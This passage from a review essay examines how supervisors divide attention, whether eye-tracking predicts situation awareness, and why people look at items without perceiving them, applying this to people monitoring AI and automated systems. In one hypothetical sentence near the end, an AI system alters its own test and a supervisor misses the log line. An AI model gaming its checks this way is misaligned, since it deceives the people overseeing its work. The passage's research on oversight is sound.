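| Log | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Diff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Metrics | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 20% |

This predicts what the supervisor will do. To set a standard for what the supervisor should do, Wickens and colleagues keep only expectancy and value, since a bright colour or a convenient position doesn't make information more useful. The scores are then 4, 3 and 4, so the supervisor should give the metrics 36% of their attention. The gap between the predicted 20% and this 36% suggests a fault in the layout. A designer could reduce the gap by moving the metrics panel closer.

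The model can fit pilots' scanning well. Eisma cites a 2011 study by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens in which the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variance in percent dwell time. This is good evidence about how pilots divide their time on average, but not about when they look, which is where Ana and Ben differed. A close fit also doesn't show that the pilots looked in the right places, because a model could accurately predict that a whole group would neglect a display.

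The four factors are hard to separate, too. Eisma notes that fast dials are also more salient, and that people may assume they are more important. Moray objected to Fitts on the same grounds, since looks at a busy instrument could reflect its movement, its importance or both. The dial experiments can't resolve this, because all six dials were equally important.

### Why an ideal observer still misses events

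Suppose an operator is right to check a panel every 20 seconds, given everything else there is to watch. If a warning lasts 5 seconds and can appear at any moment, the operator will see only one in four of these warnings unless something else draws attention to them. Missing the other three doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong. Senders and colleagues reached the same conclusion by treating displays as customers in a queue. When two displays need attention at once, one has to wait, and an event there may end before the operator looks.

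Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied this reasoning to complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Complacency usually means that people monitor an automated system too little because they trust it too much. Researchers had inferred it when people in experiments missed failures of usually reliable automation. Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure alone doesn't show complacency, since even an optimal observer will miss some. They proposed calling operators complacent only if they look at a source less often than an optimal observer would. An operator who looks more often is sceptical, and Moray later called one who looks at the optimal rate "eutactic".

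Under this definition, researchers need a gaze record and must also calculate the optimal rate. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted that researchers should measure monitoring itself as well as missed failures. One approach is to compare how often people look at the same information when they do a task by hand and when a machine does it. If they look less with automation and also miss more failures, poor monitoring becomes a more plausible explanation. But Moray and Inagaki's objection still partly applies, because a reliable machine may need less watching, and looking less could be a sensible adjustment.

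Researchers can also choose a task in which the necessary checks are known. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), where an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening a particular set of readings, so the researchers could count how many they opened. This method doesn't require calculating an optimal rate, but it treats complete verification as the right amount. If checking takes a lot of effort and the aid is nearly always right, an ideal operator might check less.

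### Three ways to set the standard

Researchers can ask experts what an operator should look at, calculate it from a model, or arrange the events themselves. Each method has trouble with rare events, which are often the ones that supervisors most need to notice.

Experts can account for things that simple models leave out, such as a reading that matters only during an engine start. But they know most about what they have often seen, and may omit a failure they have never experienced. Using experts' own scanning as the standard is no safer. In Senders's experiment, the student whose fastest dial had failed looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, and not at all in the tenth. An experienced operator may have stopped checking a quiet instrument in the same way, and under a standard based on that operator's scanning, someone who never checked the instrument would pass.

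A model makes its assumptions explicit, but its inputs usually describe normal operation. A gauge that has barely moved for a year has a bandwidth close to zero, so the sampling rule requires almost no looks at it. If the gauge then fails suddenly, the rule no longer applies, because an instantaneous jump has no highest frequency and no value of W describes it. In SEEV, the result depends on whether the formula adds expectancy and value or, as in some versions, multiplies them. If the metrics panel in the example almost never changes and its expectancy falls to 0, it should still get 30% of the supervisor's attention under the additive formula, but none under the multiplicative one, however serious a miss would be.

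A better approach for rare failures is to weigh the cost of looking against the cost of finding out late. Let k be the cost of a look, λ the number of failures per second, and c the cost of each second that a failure goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every T seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, and the total cost per second is

k/T + λcT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2k/λc). Failures that are 100 times rarer justify gaps only 10 times as long, and if discovering them late is also 100 times as harmful, the gap should stay the same. But λ and c are mostly guesses for events that have hardly ever happened. The formula also assumes that the failure is still visible at the next look and that the harm grows steadily until then, which isn't true if the damage becomes irreversible after a minute.

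When the experimenter knows exactly when and where an event occurs, they don't need to estimate an ideal rate. De Winter and colleagues used the six-dial data to score whether each student looked at a dial around the time its pointer crossed the line, and this score was related to how many crossings the student detected. But these videos had about one crossing a second, so the students always had reason to expect another. Adding events to a test gives the researcher more data but also raises expectancy, so people may look more often than they would at work.

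Keeping the events rare leaves little data, because with one event per person, each participant contributes a single yes or no. Even if all 20 participants look at the event, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers only the failures that the experimenter thought to include.

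## Do gaze measures predict what operators know and how well they perform?

An experimenter who fixes the time and place of every event can check whether a person looked at each one, whether they responded, and what they could report afterwards. De Winter and colleagues did this with the 86 students who watched six dials, to test whether an eye-movement score would predict performance better than a freeze probe. They concluded that it did. Their evidence that looking is associated with responding is good, but their comparison with freeze probes is weaker than it appears.

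### Looking and responding in the dial task

The students scored a hit if they pressed the spacebar within half a second before or after a pointer crossed its line. They were counted as looking at that dial if they fixated on a square around it within the same one-second window. The data cover about 52,600 crossings.

| | Crossings | Student pressed the spacebar |
|---|---|---|
| Student looked at the dial | 34,284 | 60.8% |
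| Student did not look at the dial | 18,343 | 28.4% |

The correlation between looking and responding was 0.31. Using the looks to guess which crossings the students had responded to would give the right answer 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for always making the same guess. De Winter and colleagues accept that this may not be accurate enough for a system that warns operators in real time.

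The 28.4% probably overstates how often students perceived crossings they never looked at. Peripheral vision may account for some of the hits on those crossings, but others were probably accidents of the scoring. One key served all six dials, and there was about one crossing a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily coincide with a crossing on another. If crossings came at random at that rate, a press at an arbitrary moment would have a 63% chance of falling within half a second of one. Each press could count for only one crossing, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Accidental hits could inflate the 60.8% too, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people perceive what they do or don't fixate.

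### Why the correlation is higher across people than across events

De Winter and colleagues also scored each student on the percentage of crossings they looked at and the percentage they responded to. Across students, these scores correlated at 0.78, far above the 0.31 for single crossings.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose one student looks at 50% of the crossings and another at 80%, and both respond at the rates in the table. The first should respond to about 45% of all crossings and the second to about 54%. This gap hardly matters on any single crossing, because the result is either a hit or a miss and depends largely on chance. But each student saw about 600 crossings, and over that many, chance shifts a student's response rate by only about two percentage points, so the gap shows clearly.

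Differences between the students may also contribute to the correlation of 0.78. An alert, motivated student will probably look at more dials and also press the key more reliably after looking. This would raise the correlation across students even if the extra looks did little by themselves. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much a student would improve if made to look more often.

The correlation across people suggests that a long gaze record can help identify who monitors well. The correlation for single events is much lower, and it is the relevant one for judging whether a particular supervisor perceived a particular warning.

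### Was the comparison fair to freeze probes?

After each 90-second video, the screen went blank and the students drew the position of each pointer on paper. Each student gave 42 answers in total and got a point for each pointer drawn on the correct side of its line. The average score was 57.7%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Across students, this score correlated at only 0.20 with the share of crossings they responded to.

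The students also tried to name the dial that had most recently crossed its line, and were right 31% of the time. When they predicted which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among six dials. Their average confidence in their answers was 4.1 out of 10.

With 42 right-or-wrong answers, luck alone would give the students' scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6 points. By this rough calculation, only about a fifth of the variance in the freeze-probe scores reflected real differences between students. A measure with that much noise can't correlate strongly with anything. Correcting for the noise in the usual way raises the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.43, which is still well below 0.78 but no longer negligible. The correction assumes that all the questions were equally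 hard, so the result is only approximate.

The gaze score had other advantages. It came from about 600 crossings instead of 42 answers, and from the same one-second windows as the responses it was supposed to predict. The students' only task was to detect crossings, and they usually had to look at a dial to do it. De Winter and colleagues criticise an earlier study for correlating freeze-probe answers about hazards with a hazard test, because the two measures were too alike, but much the same criticism applies to their own gaze score. They say future work should test whether gaze predicts later performance.

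The students also had little reason to remember where the pointers were, because the pointers moved randomly and controlled nothing. The freeze always came at the end of the video, whereas SAGAT is supposed to interrupt people at unpredictable moments. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably score higher in a meaningful task, such as running a power plant. The experiment shows that gaze can predict detection when a simple freeze probe barely does, but not how gaze would compare with a well-designed SAGAT test.

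### Drivers and air traffic controllers

*Comparison of Eye Movement Data to Direct Measures of Situation Awareness* (Moore, 2009) compared gaze with answers in two more realistic tasks. Moore wanted an alternative to probes because the US Navy needed to test software meant to improve its staff's awareness of ships, and the tests had to take place during ordinary shifts without interrupting anyone.

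In Moore's first study, 16 students watched 30-second driving scenes with either four or seven other cars. In 16 of the 24 scenes, a car did something potentially dangerous, such as tailgating or weaving. The students then saw a map of the cars and had to identify that car. Half of them followed a spoken language lesson during the scenes, as a stand-in for a phone call. Moore excluded one student because of a calibration fault.

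When students answered correctly, they had spent 44% of the event looking at the cars involved, compared with 28% when they answered wrongly. This difference came mainly from the students without the language lesson (49% compared with 28%). Among those distracted by the lesson, the difference was smaller (32% compared with 27%) and not statistically significant. These students also answered far fewer questions correctly, 39% compared with 69% for those without the lesson. So gaze was least informative about the students whose awareness was worst, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find out who has missed something.

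Other gaze measures predicted the answers less well. In scenes with four cars, students who answered correctly made fewer fixations during the event than those who answered wrongly, but with seven cars they made more. Average fixation duration didn't predict the answers. A researcher who picked one of these measures in advance could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Moore's second study used a simulator of the airspace around Los Angeles. Sixteen certified air traffic controllers took part, but equipment problems left usable gaze data from only 11. Each controller worked through two or three scenarios. Between eight and nine minutes into each scenario, Moore paused the simulation and asked ten questions about each of three aircraft. Seven questions were about the aircraft's current state, such as its altitude, and three were about its future, such as where it would land.

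The controllers answered 77% of the questions correctly. The table shows the main relationships with gaze, and its last column shows how much of the variation in the result the gaze measure accounted for. Flight strips are the panels that list each aircraft's planned route and altitude.

| Gaze measure | Result | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| More time on an aircraft in the questions | More correct answers about it | 9% |
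| More time on the flight strips | More correct answers overall | 12% |
| Attention spread more evenly over the aircraft | More correct answers about the future | 34% |
| More time on the aircraft in the questions | More work left to do after 15 minutes | 11% |
| More fixations over the whole screen | Fewer errors | 5% |

Controllers therefore tended to know more about an aircraft the longer they looked at it, but the relationship was weak. It disappeared when Moore used only the last 60 seconds of gaze data before the pause. She suggests that controllers build up their knowledge over a longer period. The shorter record is also noisier, because a minute contains few looks at any one aircraft. Either way, whether someone looked at an item just before a question may be a poor predictor of whether they know the answer.

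Controllers who spent more time looking at the three aircraft gave better answers but worked more slowly. They had more instructions left to give at the 15-minute mark, perhaps because they had neglected other traffic. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2010 conference paper by Moore and her supervisor, Leo Gugerty, as finding that controllers who looked more at important aircraft did better on both the task and the SAGAT questions. The dissertation suggests that this link depends on how one measures performance.

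Answers to the freeze-probe questions accounted for 24% of the variation in errors in this study, which included letting aircraft get too close together. Two gaze measures also predicted errors, but neither accounted for more than 6%. Moore built the two analyses differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the probes did better than the gaze measures, which is the opposite of the result in the dial experiment, and the participants here were professionals answering detailed questions about work they understood.

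All these figures are tentative. Moore tested 57 relationships between gaze and either answers or performance in the second study, and 12 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Because the study had only 11 controllers, a repeat could give quite different percentages. The result for fixations and errors is especially uncertain because Moore's text describes the relationship as both positive and negative. The table follows her statistical estimate.

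Unlike the averages, individual cases show that controllers' looks can be similar even when their understanding or actions differ. One controller looked twice at each of two aircraft and then told one to descend to the other's altitude, which caused a conflict. He apparently didn't foresee what his instruction would do. About 40 seconds later, he noticed the problem and looked back and forth between the aircraft in much the same way. In the same scenario, two controllers looked back and forth between another pair of converging aircraft. One gave an instruction in time, but the other, who was distracted by a conversation in the room, did not. It would be hard to tell from these looks alone which controller had understood the danger.

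### What the reviews found

*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that used both a bodily measure, most often eye tracking, and a direct measure of awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, breaks down these findings. Ten of the 25 studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and in four of these at least one gaze measure correlated significantly with the score. The measures that correlated with awareness were ones people can largely control, such as how often and how long they fixate on something. Blink rate and pupil size did not correlate with awareness.

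The count of four out of ten is hard to interpret. Small studies often miss real relationships. A study with 20 participants has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. But a study that tries five unrelated gaze measures has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant correlation when none exists. The count therefore can't be read as the share of tasks in which gaze reflects awareness.

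A low correlation between gaze measures and SAGAT scores could also be due to problems with SAGAT. In the studies that found no link between gaze and direct measures of awareness, gaze was still related to performance, and more strongly than the direct measures were. This fits the dial experiment but not Moore's study of controllers.

Awareness predicts performance only modestly. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found an average correlation of 0.26 with performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer analysis of 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate and positive. People can know what is happening but lack the time or skill to deal with it, or they can do well by luck without knowing, so even a perfect measure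 of awareness would often predict performance poorly. The 0.78 in the dial experiment is so high partly because the task required little beyond noticing.

Researchers are also developing models that estimate awareness from bodily signals, which is the subject of *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2026; this is T. C. Endsley, not Mica Endsley). They need to test these models on people whose data they left out of training entirely. Otherwise, a model can learn to recognise a person's habits and usual score instead of signs of awareness. The correlations in the dial experiment and in Moore's studies don't meet this standard, because they describe how gaze and performance were related in the people already studied.

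### The dispute over SAGAT

De Winter and colleagues make six objections to SAGAT and other freeze probes. They argue that the probes interrupt the task, sample sparsely, remove the displays, take people out of the situation, require conscious recall and are affected by forgetting. Endsley has replied to some of these objections, and the evidence supports her more on some points than on others.

The best evidence on interruption comes from Endsley's own review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), which *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises. None of the 11 studies it covers on this question found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, whereas 6 of 15 studies of SPAM, the real-time probe, found some harm. Freezes did affect performance in the earlier driving study, but the review suggests that such harm is not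 usual. It also found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the claim that SAGAT is mainly a memory test.

The objection about conscious recall is harder to settle. Experienced drivers change gear without thinking about it, and de Winter and colleagues argue that operators may likewise act on information they can't report. Endsley accepts that people process some information automatically, but replies that they can still retrieve it from long-term memory, that multiple-choice questions make this easier, and that people remember more when they expect questions. In the dial experiment, the students responded to about half the crossings but could report little afterwards. This result is consistent with both positions, because the students may never have been conscious of the pointers' positions, or they may have been conscious of them and forgotten within seconds.

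Probe tests sample sparsely and take away the displays, and gaze has a clear advantage on both points. Adding more freezes would only partly close the gap. Gaze can also be measured during live work, where nobody can stop the system to ask questions. De Winter and colleagues point out that supervisors of highly automated systems act only occasionally, so there may be no continuous performance to measure either. The same is probably true of people who supervise AI research, though that is an inference from other kinds of automation.

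Endsley's main argument for SAGAT is that it detects differences researchers expect to find, such as one between two display designs. It did so 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used the method as she intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. SAGAT's rates are high, but Endsley invented the method, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no difference. The rates also concern differences between groups or conditions. A test can show that one display is better than another on average and still be a poor guide to what one operator knows.

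De Winter and colleagues list studies in which SAGAT scores predicted individual performance, with correlations mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, but many of these had 20 participants or fewer. The largest, a 1997 driving study by Gugerty with 190 people, found a correlation of 0.44 after averaging over at least 84 trials per person. Six other studies, all with fewer than 50 participants, found weak, nonsignificant or negative relationships. In a 2006 study of 89 people by Frank Durso and colleagues, adding SAGAT to a set of cognitive and other tests did not improve predictions of air traffic control performance. This suggests that SAGAT may predict performance partly because it reflects general ability. The same could be true of gaze scores, and the dial experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include such tests.

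*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice and says that eye tracking captures only Level 1 SA. That limit is a good reason to prefer SAGAT for testing whether operators understand a situation, but it matters less for testing only whether they took in a critical item, which is a Level 1 question. The recommendation also doesn't rest on strong evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The reviews of eye tracking reported no reliability figures.

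To compare gaze measures with questions more fairly, researchers would ask operators about the same items whose fixations they score, at unpredictable moments in a task the operators care about. They would ask enough questions to separate real differences from luck, and test both measures against performance later in the task. Moore's study of controllers came closest, since she matched gaze on each aircraft with questions about that aircraft, but it had only 11 people.

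## How can someone look straight at something and fail to perceive it?

Jeremy Wolfe, Anna Kosovicheva and Benjamin Wolfe argued in 2022 that looked-but-failed-to-see errors come from the ordinary limits of vision. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) summarises their argument that seeing an object involves three processes. The visual system selects some items for closer processing, accumulates evidence about what they are, and stops when there is enough evidence or the person gives up.

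Each process can fail. A driver may look too far from a motorcycle to make it out, look at it too briefly to recognise it, or stop searching too soon and pull out. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, brighter clothing for motorcyclists won't help a driver who saw the motorcycle and then forgot it.

### Attention on something else

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term, asked people to judge which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, an extra object appeared with the cross. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports that about 25% of people missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object appeared slightly to one side. When Mack and Rock swapped the positions, so that the object appeared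 where people were looking, about 75% missed it. People had probably shifted their attention to the cross without moving their eyes.

Simons and Chabris used a longer and more natural scene, a video of two teams passing basketballs. Observers counted the passes made by one team. In the most dramatic version, described in Noba's *Failures of Awareness*, a woman in a gorilla suit walked in, faced the camera, thumped her chest and left after nine seconds on screen. Half of the people who counted passes by the team in white missed her. Across the experiments, people were more likely to notice an unexpected figure if it resembled the players they were following. Noticing also depended on the difficulty of the counting task, but apparently not on the figure's distance from those players.

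Daniel Memmert later recorded people's eye movements as they watched the gorilla video. *Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014) reports that neither how often people fixated on the gorilla nor how long they looked at it predicted whether they noticed it. The paper suggests that people who noticed the gorilla looked at it no longer than the others because they were still trying to count passes.

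*The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested 24 radiologists as they searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although 12 of them had looked straight at it. If the four who reported it had also looked straight at it, only 4 of the 16 who looked at the gorilla perceived it. That would make *p*, the probability of perceiving a fixated item, 0.25 for this gorilla. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.52.

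People also miss things that matter to their task, not just irrelevant things like a gorilla during a search for cancer. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing beside it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

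Experience may help by teaching people what to expect. General ability seems to matter much less. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found little relationship between scores on standard cognitive tests and noticing unexpected objects, so employers probably couldn't use such tests to select supervisors who notice the unexpected.

Hults and colleagues count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected and people could do their main task without detecting it. Once someone notices one odd object, they start watching for others, so a seeded item can test for inattentional blindness only once per person.

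### Search, recognition and decision errors

Radiologists also miss the tumours they are searching for. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to find out why. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains their method, which sorts each missed nodule on a chest X-ray by how long the radiologist looked at it:

| Gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | Type of error | Assumed cause | Share of errors |
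|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search | The radiologist never looked there | About 30% |
| Less than 600 ms | Recognition | The radiologist looked but did not pick the nodule out from the background | About 25% |
| More than 600 ms | Decision | The radiologist picked it out but judged it wrongly | About 45% |

If these labels are right, the radiologists looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. In the decision errors, they would have perceived the nodule but misjudged what it meant, so these errors would not be failures of perception-level SA.

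But the 600-millisecond threshold is arbitrary. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so no single cut-off can be correct for all of them. If a faint nodule takes a full second to recognise, a radiologist who looks at it for 700 milliseconds and misses it has made a recognition error, but the method would count it as a decision error. Dwell time also can't distinguish someone who is considering a shadow from someone whose mind has wandered.

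Radiologists often look for a long time at nodules they miss. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that when radiologists fixated a nodule but missed it, they looked at it for 3.10 seconds on average. By contrast, they made 50–80% of their correct decisions that an area was normal within the first second. In one study, every decision not to report a nodule after more than three seconds of looking was wrong. A long look with no report can therefore be a sign of a missed nodule. When researchers used dwell times to show radiologists which places to check again, performance improved by 16%.

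The distance threshold of 2.8 degrees suits a nodule on an X-ray but would be far too generous for text. In the earlier example of a log on a 27-inch monitor, each line was about half a degree high, so this threshold would count a fixation five lines above a critical entry as a look at it.

The shares also change with the task and the search strategy. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in searches of chest CT scans. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. Search errors made up 60% of the misses by radiologists who looked across a whole CT slice before moving to the next, but 30% of the misses by those who kept their eyes on one region and scrolled through the slices. Kundel and Nodine's percentages therefore may not apply to supervisors reading logs.

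### Rare targets and second targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what to look for. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but about 30% when only one display in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target may stop searching sooner, or want more evidence before deciding they have found one.

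Finding one problem can also make people miss another. Radiologists call these later misses "satisfaction of search", though the searcher need not feel satisfied. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* describes a study in which radiologists had fixated about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition errors were 20% more common with several targets than with one. Someone who finds a bug in a diff may be at similar risk of missing the next one, although the evidence comes from images.

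### Missing a change

To notice that something has changed while they weren't looking, people have to remember the old version and compare it with the new one. Change blindness is the failure to notice such a change, even a large one. Simons and Chabris cite an experiment in which observers often failed to notice that two people in a photograph had exchanged heads if the swap happened during a saccade. In another, people were giving directions to a stranger when two others walked between them carrying a door. Many didn't notice that a different person had taken the stranger's place.

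Looking at a changing object helps people notice the change, but they can still miss it. *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* (Chetverikov, Kuvaldina and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people looked at the changing item and still missed the change on about 40% of trials. Researchers call these looks "attentive blank stares".

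Chetverikov and colleagues studied what happens before such a stare. They showed people a grid of 25 symbols resembling traffic signs, blanked the screen for 83 milliseconds, and showed the grid again with one symbol changed. The two versions alternated until the person either found the change or looked near the changed symbol long enough to see both versions and then looked away. A second experiment used the position of the mouse cursor instead of gaze. People found about 55% of the changes.

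On trials where nothing changed, the researchers picked an ordinary symbol for comparison. Even when people missed a change, they fixated the changing symbol more often than these unchanging ones, but each fixation was shorter. Some information about the change apparently affected where they looked, even though they didn't report the change. So a supervisor may keep glancing at a number without knowing that it has changed.

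### Thoughts elsewhere

People can also look at a display while thinking about something unrelated. For *Vigilance impossible* (2015), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in the cockpit. In many laboratory studies, people monitor less well as time passes, but these pilots did not steadily get worse. Other tasks often interrupted them, and they missed things as a result. When nothing interrupted them, they reported that their minds often wandered.

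The pilots often let their minds wander only when it would do little harm. But when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Supervisors therefore face a dilemma, because extra duties distract them and having too little to do lets their thoughts drift. This evidence depends on pilots' own reports of their thoughts. A gaze record might look normal while a pilot's mind wandered. In other studies, pilots have fixated a display showing the wrong autopilot mode without reacting to it.

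### Perceiving without looking

A researcher can also make the opposite error and conclude that someone missed an item they never fixated, when they perceived it from the corner of their eye. Barnhart and Goldinger describe a magic trick that Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler performed for 20 people. The magician made a cigarette vanish by dropping it into his lap in full view, and only two people saw it fall. When the group watched the trick again, all 20 saw it fall but only four moved their eyes to it, so the other 16 perceived it without looking at it directly.

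The cigarette was visible for about 140 milliseconds and an eye movement takes at least 150 to plan and make, so viewers hardly had time to look. Barnhart and Goldinger therefore used a slower trick, in which a coin slid across a mat for about 550 milliseconds while the magician showed the camera the inside of a cup. Of the 33 people who watched this video first, 18 missed the movement. This time, the eye movements of people who noticed the coin differed from those of people who didn't.

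Another 34 people first watched three videos in which the coin stayed still, and only 6 of them missed it when it moved. After each video, the researchers had asked where the coin was, so people had learned what to watch. Knowing what they would be asked seems to have outweighed any drop in watchfulness caused by the uneventful videos.

Researchers sometimes allow for peripheral vision by estimating a useful field of view, the area around a fixation that someone can attend to without moving their eyes. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* notes that studies of flat medical images have used a circle 5 degrees across. Its own study of CT scans used 2.5 degrees, partly because the useful field shrinks as images become more complex. Halving the diameter reduces the area by three quarters, so the choice of circle can greatly change how much of a display a person appears to have missed.

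### What does "not perceived" mean?

Nartker and colleagues' 2023 article distinguishes six reasons someone might say they didn't see an item. The log examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The person saw the item but did not retain it | A supervisor reads an error message and has forgotten it 200 lines later |
| Confidence | The person saw something but was too unsure to report it | A supervisor glimpses a red line scrolling past and doesn't mention it |
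| Noticing | The person saw the item but it did not register as anything in particular | A supervisor reads past a repeated entry |
| Degraded vision | The person saw only a blur or some basic features | A warning at the edge of vision looks like ordinary grey text |
| No conscious perception | The visual system processed the item but the person did not experience it | A warning affects a later response, though the supervisor was never aware of it |
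| No perception at all | Visual processing failed at a very early stage | A symbol changes during a saccade |

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether someone can consciously see something without noticing it, and about whether unconscious perception exists.

Drivers may look at something and then forget it. In a simulator study that Nartker and colleagues cite, drivers waiting to pull out sometimes fixated an approaching motorcycle but failed to report it. This was more likely when they moved their heads more often after fixating it, which suggests that later information interfered with their memory of the motorcycle.

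Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for inattentional blindness. In an earlier version of the gorilla experiment, a woman with an umbrella walked through the ball game. Simons and Chabris report that 35% of people noticed her when they watched the whole video. When the video stopped while she was still on the court, viewers had almost no time to forget her, yet only 7% reported noticing her.

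*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people see more than they report, using five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, which used Mack and Rock's cross task, a red line appeared near the left or right edge of the display, and 107 of the 374 people in the analysis said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 people about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on. They guessed correctly 63.6% of the time, when chance was 50%.

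The researchers also showed some people no extra object, to find out how readily people say yes. In the largest experiment, 71% of those who saw an extra shape said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those who saw none. From these hit and false-alarm rates, H and FA, signal detection theory gives a measure of caution:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The two z values are 0.55 and −1.45 (after a small correction), so c is 0.45. A c of zero would mean no bias toward yes or no, and a positive c means people tend to say no. Nartker and colleagues conclude that people under-report what they see, and that inattention weakens awareness but doesn't eliminate it. But this tendency to say no doesn't prove their conclusion by itself, because it is reasonable to want strong evidence before claiming to have seen something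 unexpected.

In one of two critical reviews that *eLife* published with Nartker and colleagues' paper, the reviewer calculated how much the findings should change estimates of inattentional blindness. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 people guessed the wrong side, so about 39 of the 68 correct answers were probably lucky guesses. That leaves 29 who may have seen the line. If they are counted as having noticed it, the rate of blindness falls from 28.6% to 20.9%. In the largest experiment, the same calculation lowers the rate by less than three percentage points.

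Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the line or didn't. They think perception comes in degrees. The 63.6% could come either from about a quarter of the group knowing the answer or from everyone having a faint impression.

Confidence ratings might have helped settle the matter. In the third experiment, 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, but as a group they located the line better than chance. The reviewer suspects that some of them answered carelessly, because 18 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those 18 were right. By a rough calculation, removing all 18 would lower the group's accuracy from about 60% to 58%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing in a group this small. People who were moderately confident that they had noticed nothing did no better than chance.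 This also suggests that some of the highly confident answers were mistakes, since people who are more certain they saw nothing should not guess better.

The other reviewer objected that many earlier studies, including the gorilla experiment, had asked more than one yes-or-no question, and suggested that people might guess correctly because of unconscious priming. Nartker and colleagues reply that a deliberate judgement about an object is normally evidence of conscious perception, but they call this interpretation tentative.

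This dispute matters less for supervision than for theories of consciousness. A supervisor who can guess which side a warning appeared on 64% of the time, but only after being told there was one, can't act on it. So it makes sense to count an item as perceived only if the person can report it or respond to it. Testers should still ask specific questions, because asking only whether people noticed anything unusual will miss some of what they know. They should also include sessions with no critical item, to measure false alarms. Microsaccades (tiny eye movements during a fixation) and brain signals may provide further evidence.

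### Reading text and numbers

Most of these experiments used pictures, videos or moving objects, so we can only infer that their results apply to logs and tables. People can rarely read small text from the corner of the eye, so a missing fixation is better evidence that someone missed a log entry than that they missed a falling cigarette.

Supervisors checking a log for errors expect to find some, so missing one is more like a radiologist missing a nodule than someone missing a gorilla. Recognition and decision errors are likely, and rare errors should be especially easy to miss. Inattentional blindness is more likely when supervisors weren't looking for that kind of problem. For example, a supervisor checking whether an AI system's code runs might not notice a line showing that the system had altered its own test, even while looking straight at it.

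Expectations can also affect how people read words. Simons and Chabris report that people doing Mack and Rock's cross task usually noticed their own name when it appeared unexpectedly, but tended to miss it if one letter was different. This suggests that a familiar word attracts attention through its meaning, and that a small error in it may go unnoticed. A supervisor reading a log could just as easily miss 0.19 in place of 0.91.

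Change blindness is likely on dashboards, where a number may change between two looks and leave no trace of its old value. A diff reduces the problem by marking changes, so the reader doesn't have to remember the earlier version. Long logs strain memory more, and a reader's eyes can keep moving along the lines while their mind wanders.

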